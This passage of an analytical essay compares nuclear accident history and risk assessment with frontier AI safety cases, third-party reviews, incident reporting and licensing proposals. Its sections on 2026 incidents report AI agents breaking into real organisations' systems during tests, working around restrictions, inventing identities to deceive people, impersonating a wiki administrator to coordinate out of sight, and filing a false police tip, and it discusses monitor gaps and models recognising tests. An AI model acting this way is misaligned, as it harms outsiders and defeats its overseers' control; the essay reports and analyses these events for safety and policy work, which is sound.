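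In 1992 the IAEA group revised its judgement. Some of the crew's supposed violations had not been against the rules. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. The group now put more weight on the design, the poor safety analysis and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. It still faulted the crew for breaking the 15-rod rule and for altering the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power.

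Steinberg is sure that the surge began only after the operator pressed the shutdown button, while the IAEA group left open what started it. The group's caution seems right, but the disagreement matters little for safety, since a shutdown button must never add power. Less than six weeks after the explosion, the authorities had already announced remedies, including keeping more rods in the core and adding fixed absorbers.

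### Fifteen metres at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on Japan's Pacific coast with six boiling-water reactors. The reactors followed a General Electric design common in the United States, so Western engineers could not dismiss the accident as the result of a bad design from a secretive state, as they could with Chernobyl.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the ground around the first four units and poured into their basements. It disabled diesel generators, the switchboards that distributed their current, many of the batteries, and the seawater pumps that carried decay heat away. Only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators, at the sixth unit, kept supplying power. Steam-driven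 pumps kept two of the cores covered with water for a day or more, but all three eventually melted. Hydrogen explosions tore buildings apart, and about 154,000 people had to leave their homes.

One wave disabled nearly every backup because most depended on equipment at or below the same ground level. Heights in the table are in metres above the port's reference sea level.

| Date | Height | What it refers to |
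|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | Tsunami assumed in the original licence, based on a wave recorded nearby in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 | TEPCO's revised design height, raised to 6.1 in 2009 |
| From construction | 10 | Ground around the first four units |
| 2008 | 15.7 | TEPCO's estimate from the government's 2002 earthquake assessment |
| 2011 | About 13 at the shore, up to 15.5 around the buildings | The tsunami that came |

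In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion judged that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and 6 per cent for any particular stretch. When TEPCO's engineers applied this assessment to the plant in 2008, they calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. That July, Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, decided to have a civil engineering society study the question further and did not order new defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

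A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about one in 500 a year. If a manager in 2008 had given the government's assessment only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the yearly risk of such a wave would still have been one in 5,000. If the wave would melt a core, that is twice the NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes. TEPCO had reason to think a wave might do so, because a 2006 study with the regulator had found that water above ground level could cut off all power.

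The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another utility, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and met a wave of about 13 metres. Its ground was at an elevation of 14.8 metres, although the first tsunami estimate there had been only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, had pressed for the extra height because of a great tsunami in the year 869. The earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, leaving the ground less than a metre above the wave. One power line from the grid survived, and the reactors shut down safely. At Fukushima, TEPCO had cut a bluff of about 30 metres down to 10 metres before building the plant.

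Onagawa shows that a company could act on uncertain history, though its margin was so thin that it was also lucky. The Tokai plant, further south, may be the more useful comparison, since few owners can move an existing plant to higher ground. After a new local tsunami estimate in 2007, Tokai's owner raised the wall around the seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there. Water got in where the work was unfinished and knocked out one pump, but the others kept running.

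### What American studies had found

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, part of Blandford and May's 2012 study, describes the loss of all power as a long-recognised weak point. In 1988 the NRC began to require each plant to show that it could manage without alternating current for a set time, usually four or eight hours. A 1990 NRC study of five plants included Peach Bottom, which has the same type of containment as Fukushima's first five units. The study attributed about half of Peach Bottom's core-damage risk from failures inside the plant to a loss of all power. It also estimated that if the core melted, the containment had a roughly even chance of failing early.

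Doubts about this containment went back even further. It is small for the reactor's power because it relies on a pool of water to condense escaping steam. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, then a senior adviser at the AEC, proposed that the agency stop accepting such designs. Joseph Hendrie, who later chaired the NRC, found the idea attractive but replied that it "could well be the end of nuclear power". The pool did help in 2011 by trapping a large share of the radioactive particles that passed through it.

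Under Japan's 1990 safety guide, designers did not need to consider a long loss of alternating current, on the assumption that workers would be able to repair the power lines or generators. But the American rule would not have protected Fukushima either, because the plant's first two units had no outside power for nine days.

### The inquiry and the courts

In July 2012, investigators appointed by Japan's parliament, the National Diet, published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. They concluded that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012). They blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that they called the relationship "regulatory capture", meaning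 that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so Japan in 2011 still had the conflict of interest that Congress had removed from the AEC in 1974.

The investigators found that the regulator had also failed to pass on some warnings. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosion. It told the Japanese regulator, which did not tell the utilities. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the inquiry, put much of the blame on Japanese culture, including a "reluctance to question authority". This is hard to accept as the main explanation, because American engineers and officials had similarly failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse.

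TEPCO's defence is that the 2008 estimate rested on contested science, and this has some force. The government's earthquake experts rated their confidence in the 2002 probability as low, a national disaster council did not adopt that scenario for its own planning, and the 2011 earthquake was far bigger than the one they had described. On the whole, the courts have sided with the defendants:

- **Criminal charges.** A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives in 2019, and a higher court upheld this in 2023. One of the three later died. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of the other two final in March 2025.
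- **The state.** In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three to one that the government did not owe damages. The majority reasoned that a seawall based on the 2008 estimate would not have stopped the real wave, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions.
- **Shareholders' claim.** In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned this in June 2025.

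TEPCO itself has to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault. The judges had to decide whether particular people were to blame, or whether a particular wall would have worked. TEPCO's engineers had more options in 2008. They could have installed watertight doors, or put a generator and switchboard further up the hill, before anyone settled the seismological questions. Either measure would have helped whichever direction the water came from.

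### The four questions again

| | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone describe the failure mode? | Yes. Engineers had measured both the steam effect and the rod fault. | Yes. TEPCO had calculated a 15.7-metre wave and knew that flooding could cut off all power. |
| Did those responsible judge it likely enough to matter? | No. They thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. | Not enough to act before further study. |
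| Did it change designs or rules? | Slightly. The 15-rod minimum followed the Leningrad accident. | Slightly. TEPCO adapted some pumps to waves of about 6 metres. |
| Did the people running the plant know? | The director was on the mailing list. The operators did not know the reason for the rule. | Some managers did. The crews had not trained for losing power and instruments together. |

The American pattern therefore holds in both countries. The two accidents also support the Kemeny Commission, which blamed the handling of warnings, more than Charles Perrow, who expected accidents from combinations of failures that nobody could foresee. That is not very reassuring, because the Commission's report had been public for more than six years when Chernobyl exploded and for 31 when the tsunami reached Fukushima. In fairness to those who hesitated, other plants also had lists of alarming possibilities,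 most of which have never happened.

### Counting meltdowns

Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one so far. The observed rate depends on what is counted.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | One in 6,700 |
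| Reactor cores destroyed in those accidents | 5 | One in 4,000 |
| The same, plus four earlier partial melts | 9 | One in 2,200 |

One of the four earlier cases was the fast breeder reactor near Detroit, part of which melted in 1966, ten years after the safeguards committee had doubts about it. The other three involved gas-cooled reactors in Switzerland and France.

If the true rate were one in 20,000, as WASH-1400 estimated, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 8 per cent. That is evidence against the estimate but does not refute it. At one in a million, the figure AEC officials had long assumed, the chance would be less than one in 700,000. Counting the five destroyed cores separately lowers the chance under WASH-1400's estimate to 0.4 per cent, which looks like much stronger evidence against it, but that calculation treats the five losses as independent, and three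 of them resulted from the same tsunami.

Analysts also disagree about which reactors belong in the comparison. WASH-1400 described American water-cooled plants, so its defenders can fairly leave out Chernobyl. Its estimate would then give two or more accidents a chance of about 26 per cent. The defenders can't leave out Fukushima so easily, because its reactors resembled Peach Bottom and Rasmussen's team had called the risk from tidal waves negligible. Analysts who calculated the accident rate in 2011 divided by only about 14,500 reactor-years, so their rate was nearly 40 per cent higher than the same accidents give today. Others object to any average over seven decades, since plants have improved.

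Average accident rates also hide the differences between plants. In February 1986 Ukraine's power minister, Vitaly Sklyarov, told the magazine *Soviet Life* that the odds of a meltdown were one in 10,000 years. RBMKs had run for little more than 100 reactor-years by then, so his estimate implied about a 1 per cent chance of an accident so early. The measurements from Leningrad and Ignalina were a better guide to the RBMK's danger than any overall rate. At Fukushima, too, the government's own assessment was a better guide, and it implied a risk of about one in 500 a year for that stretch of coast.

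## Risk assessments and near misses in AI

Reactor engineers had overall estimates of risk and records of particular faults before their accidents. Frontier AI developers now publish both, though their risk estimates are much rougher than the Reactor Safety Study's. Most of the fault records became public in the summer of 2026, when two developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had acted on real computer systems outside their tests.

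### What developers publish

A developer usually begins by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or closer study. Anthropic's thresholds include automating AI research and helping to develop new chemical and biological weapons. The developer then runs evaluations, which test whether a model is near a threshold or misbehaves under pressure, and publishes the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its Claude models covered cheating on tasks and, for the first time, included a detailed search for signs of misalignment. OpenAI and Google publish similar policies and cards.

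An evaluation has the same limitation as a design-basis accident, because a good result shows only that the model handled the situations its testers thought of. Developers have begun to write safety cases to argue that a model is safe enough overall. A safety case is a structured argument that supports its conclusion with a set of claims and each claim with evidence. British nuclear regulators have required safety cases for decades. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early one for the company's models. It concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

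Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and builds its misalignment section on eight claims. In short, these are that:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely.
4. Severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm.
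5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the second and fourth kinds.
6. They are somewhat likely to prevent one from the third.
7. The list of threats is good enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

This argument uses defence in depth, and like a row of backup pumps, its layers can all fail from the same cause. Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence, and rates each as showing at most that such misalignment is "unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that each line is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as if it is badly misaligned. If the four are independent, together they favour the sound model by 256 to one (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). If they all wrongly assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, they may favour it by little more than four to one, or not at all. The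 limitations Anthropic lists for the section include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

### One hazard, step by step

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a way to make such arguments more systematic. Assessors go through the aspects of a system one at a time, such as its capabilities, knowledge and tools, and look for hazards in each. They trace each hazard forwards to the harm it might cause and backwards from the harm to its causes, much as Rasmussen's team did with event trees and fault trees. Where they lack data, they break a step into smaller ones, choose a range for its likelihood and write down their reasons. They follow a workbook throughout the process.

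Take the hazard that an agent sitting a cybersecurity test attacks a real organisation. The aspects that create it are skill at finding weaknesses in software and a connection to the internet. Four things have to happen:

- Someone leaves a test that should be sealed off connected to the internet. Assume one run in 1,000.
- The agent acts on outside people or systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a figure for this. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent.
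- Nothing blocks the action. Testers normally switch off a model's cybersecurity safeguards to measure its full ability, so this is a certainty.
- The action gets the agent into a real system. Assume one time in ten.

The estimate is therefore:

0.001 × 0.21 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.000021

This comes to about three cases in 141,000 runs, which matches what Anthropic found when it first searched that many records of its own cybersecurity tests. But the two assumed figures were chosen to produce that match. Assuming one in 100 for both would fit just as well, so an assessor could not tell which step was the weak one.

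Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves had failed, because a valve at one plant is much like a valve at another. The nearest thing to a failure rate for an AI agent is nine in 43 by the institute's count and three in 141,000 by Anthropic's. The first rate is nearly 10,000 times the second. Much of the gap is probably because most of Anthropic's runs had no working connection, and the two counts also used different definitions. The institute's figure is itself uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 11 to 35 per cent, and it applies to one model in one kind of test, so the next model will need a new figure.

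AI analysts also lack the equivalent of a plant's drawings. An engineer could see from Surry's drawings that two reactors shared a diesel generator, but researchers can't yet examine a trained network and tell which parts several safe behaviours all depend on. Rasmussen's team could put an upper limit on the harm from an accident because they knew how much radioactive material a core held. Nobody has a comparable limit for the harm a very capable agent could cause.

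The Reactor Safety Study could be far off even with all these advantages, so a single number for the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe deserves very little trust. Tracing the steps is still worthwhile. Anyone who had written out this chain before 2026 would have noticed that the third step was certain, so the outcome depended entirely on sealing the test properly, and could have asked for a second barrier.

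### METR's review of the August report

The closest AI counterpart to the Lewis review comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models and examines developers' safety arguments. Its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low" as of July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the previous report rated it "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also gave "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the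 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

AI models' limited capability protects people much as low power did at Davis-Besse in 1977, and the protection shrinks with each stronger model. METR's agreement is therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026 but provides little evidence about later models. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

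METR's reviewers also read an internal version of the report, with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. The examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the fifth and sixth claims depend heavily on monitoring, and anyone who read only the public version, even all 186 pages, would have formed too favourable a view of it. The AEC's unpublished accident study of 1965 was likewise less reassuring than what the public could read.

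In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic made its case. It found the company's own evidence, which included a small staff survey, inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, had also relied on outside evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Millions of ordinary conversations are good evidence against a fault that strikes at random, but poor evidence about a model that would misbehave only in rare, high-stakes situations. Similarly, the early reactor-years without an accident could not show that accidents were very rare.

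In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold only works if somebody can tell when a model crosses it, and according to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this had become so easy for its models that the results were no longer informative.

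Anthropic's seventh claim is that its list of threats is sufficient. The objection that Lewis and colleagues made to event trees also applies here, because nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Anthropic spends about two pages on the claim. METR goes further and questions whether Anthropic would detect even the dangers on the list.

The two reviews faced different kinds of uncertainty. Rasmussen's team gave numerical error ranges, so Lewis and colleagues could show where the ranges were too narrow. Anthropic's headline ratings are in words, so a reader can't tell from them whether the change from "very low" to "low" meant twice the risk or 100 times the risk. More numbers might not help yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not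 make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" such claims.

The Lewis group, which included both critics and defenders and had a year to work, was much more independent than METR's reviewers. METR's October review had three contributors, who described it as "relatively lightweight" and based it on a single document. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR had better terms for the November review, with access to extensive private data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

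Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator. They are less damaging to the October review, since reviewers trying to do Anthropic a favour would probably not have called its evidence "far from adequate". The ties are more likely to affect which questions reviewers think to ask, and that is hard to see from outside.

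### Agents outside their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The test instructions had described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access.

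Anthropic had found the three cases by searching the 141,000 records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while collecting records to share with METR, the company found a fourth intrusion, from January, in a set of connected tests that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

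All four cases took place in tests built by the same partner, so they look like a common-cause failure. The search might also have a common-cause failure, because a model that failed to detect a problem with an action could also fail to detect it in the record. Claude identified all four known cases again, which is some evidence against this.

The UK institute published a report of its own incident on 4 August. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes the most serious run, in which an agent invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Moody also covers a case that emerged in early September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, posed as one of its administrators, and used the site as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI had apparently known about this for many months.

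Then on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

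| Incident | When it happened | How long it took to come out |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August and published it on 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 2026 | About two months to detect and report, and public on 9 October |
| OpenAI agents on the wiki | Impersonation began on 26 May | Public in early September |

The crew at Davis-Besse knew within half an hour that a valve had stuck open, although the lesson was later lost. After the January intrusion, nobody at Anthropic realized for seven months that there was anything to learn from it. At least in detection, this is a worse position than the nuclear industry's in 1977.

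Unlike reactor engineers, AI developers can replay an incident. Nobody could rerun Three Mile Island with a better gauge to see whether the operators would still have cut the water. When Anthropic edited the record of one intrusion to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. A developer could replay the moments before an incident 1,000 times in a sealed copy of the environment and count how often the model goes on to do something worse. That would directly measure the kind of probability that the NRC's precursor programme has to calculate from event trees, though a model might behave differently if it recognised the copy.

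The replay also bears on who or what was to blame. Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about the letter. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the matter could have been handled better. In September Anthropic described the actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. It said Claude had kept to the exercises it was given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide evidence or work with other agents. Both descriptions can be true. The open connection was necessary for the harm, just as the stuck valve was at Three Mile Island, but it doesn't explain why a model that recognised the danger carried on.

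Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute changed some of their practices afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the third step in the chain above is no longer certain. In October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The UK institute no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

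These remedies are sensible and came much faster than the fire rules that followed Browns Ferry, but they mostly contain the problem. The new classifier can limit what a misaligned agent reaches, but it doesn't change the behaviour seen in the replay. Anthropic's researchers will have to do that through training.

### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission was the first authority to use formal powers over these incidents under an AI law. Euronews reported in October, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the European Union. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which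 could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales if it finds a breach of the AI Act.

Whether the Act applies is disputed, because it exempts research and the breaches happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting this in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's side seems stronger in principle, because the exemption makes sense if tests affect only the people running them, and these tests reached outsiders who had not consented. It is much less certain that the law's text supports the Commission.

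### Who has to be told

American nuclear plants must report accidents, as well as any condition that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job, even if nobody needed the system at the time. They telephone the NRC within hours about the more urgent events and usually send a written report within 60 days.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes something similar for AI, and defends each part by comparison with American practice in nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would also have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would then help revise the developer's safety and security procedures. Nobody had the job of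 helping to revise procedures when engineers wrote their warnings about Davis-Besse. But the proposal covers systems after deployment, and would need to be extended to testing to cover most of the incidents of 2026.

Some laws already require AI developers to report incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. But developers must also report, even if no harm results, when a model deceives them to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour limit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable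 models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and it also defines these mainly by the harm done.

By the nuclear standard, developers would have to report a test connected to the internet by mistake, whether or not an agent used the connection. The same standard would cover another fault that Anthropic disclosed in August, a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The gap resembles the feedwater valves that workers left shut at Three Mile Island, because in both cases the safeguard looked fine until someone checked. Under California's definition, developers would not clearly have to report either fault, or most of the summer's intrusions, which are not known to have injured anyone.

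California's reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders, and it now faces a possible investigation partly because it published what it found. Companies should still be held accountable for breaking into other people's systems, but searching should be compulsory too, so that developers who search carefully don't look worse than those who don't.

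### Do small incidents foreshadow large ones?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that such incidents help to predict catastrophes. An agent that attacks the wrong computer because somebody misconfigured a test is very different from one that escapes human control. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Counting minor events has misled other industries. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had treated its low rate of personal injuries as evidence that its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so the low injury rate was weak evidence that an explosion was unlikely.

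Whether small incidents are precursors of a catastrophe depends on which incidents are counted. An AI agent that crosses the boundary of its test, with nobody noticing for seven months, is a precursor because almost any account of losing control of an AI system includes those two steps. A chatbot's rude answer is not, just as a sprained ankle at a refinery is not a precursor of an explosion. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog make a similar case for studying small failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change. Once researchers can point to a real example, others can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

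The January intrusion matters even if Claude's behaviour was innocent confusion. The risk report's argument relies on safeguards to stop a misaligned model, but in this case they neither blocked the intrusion nor raised an alarm. They would not have blocked a model with worse aims either.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A model that behaved well until it was capable enough to misbehave successfully would leave no precursors of its own, so a year without them would be consistent with both a safe model and a very dangerous one. In that case, reports about failed safeguards are more useful than reports about misbehaving agents, because a gap in a classifier can be found while every model is still behaving perfectly.

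## Licences, on-site evaluators and self-policing for AI

Regulators receive incident reports after something has gone wrong. Legislators, developers and campaigners have also proposed ways to check frontier AI developers beforehand. Most of these proposals resemble nuclear power's licences, resident inspectors, industry-run inspectorate or special liability law.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with the two arrangements already in place.

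| | Who examines the models | Can the government stop a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Yes, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes. Every advanced model needs approval before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
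| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | The accord gives it no such power | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | The developers, with checks by the European Commission | Yes, by restricting its sale in the EU | Law |

The European Union is furthest ahead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, whereas a nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate.

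California, New York and Illinois have passed laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, a recent change. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called another draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

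Nuclear regulation took the opposite course. In the early 1970s Minnesota tried to impose much stricter limits on radioactive releases than the AEC's, and the courts ruled that only the AEC could set such limits. While the case was still being argued, the AEC proposed much tighter limits. Other critics were also pressing for this, but the episode is a reason to let states set stricter rules than a new federal regulator does.

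### Approval before release

*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for prior approval. It proposes that a regulator name the major risks and set a limit for each, and that a developer show its activities stay below those limits before it goes ahead. The evidence would cover how the model behaves, what researchers can learn from its internal workings and how the developer trained it, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer would have to wait. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) calls this principle a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation.

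In 1956 the burden of proof was formally on the applicant, but the AEC granted a permit for the fast breeder reactor near Detroit despite its own safeguards committee's doubts. Such a rule helps only if the regulator is willing to refuse permits.

It must also be possible to check whether a model meets a numerical limit. Suppose the limit is one catastrophic action in a million tasks. By the calculation used earlier for reactors, about three million test tasks without such an action would show with 95 per cent confidence that the model meets it. A developer can run three million tests, which nobody could do with reactors. But if customers then give the model a million tasks a day, the limit allows an average of one catastrophic action a day. At that rate of use, confirming a limit of one a year would take more than a billion tests without a catastrophic action, and the tests would have to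 resemble real use so closely that the model can't distinguish them from it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that this can work yet. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that decisions to block a model will inevitably rest on disputed judgement. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he prefers to cap the amount of computation that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure much more easily than how dangerous a model is.

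#### Who chooses the accidents?

Deciding what to test for gives people as much influence as setting the limit. The AEC's experts chose the largest pipe break as the accident to test for, and three manufacturers left out the kind of small leak that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the safety standards. Those standards could focus too narrowly on one hazard, as nuclear regulation focused on the largest pipe break before Three Mile Island. The AI equivalent might be a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, which every developer learns to pass. If developers chose the hazards themselves, they might omit those they haven't thought of or would rather not find. Private auditors have an additional problem, because a developer choosing between them has reason to prefer the one whose list of hazards is more familiar.

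The nuclear record suggests giving outsiders a formal part in listing hazards. General Electric, the safeguards committee and Carlyle Michelson at the Tennessee Valley Authority all pointed to accidents missing from the official list, and nobody had to give them a proper answer. A regulator for AI could keep a short compulsory list of hazards, make each developer add those specific to its model, and let anyone propose others. It would have to accept each proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. Some proposals would be frivolous or self-interested, as General Electric's partly was, but reading them would be a small burden compared with missing a good one.

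#### Can the regulator keep up?

The Commerce Department already has a test centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan for compulsory checks before release and warns that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The AEC's experience in the late 1960s supports this. Its caseload far outgrew its staff, and it issued permits with important safety questions still open.

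AI regulators would at least have few developers to oversee. If six companies each released five models a year, and a thorough review took one team 60 days, the work would take 1,800 team-days, enough for five teams working every day of the year. The institute thinks that, with about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Stein and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Hatz, propose that private auditors check governance and security while a public body tests for the gravest dangers. That division seems sensible, because a mistake in testing for the gravest dangers is much harder to put right.

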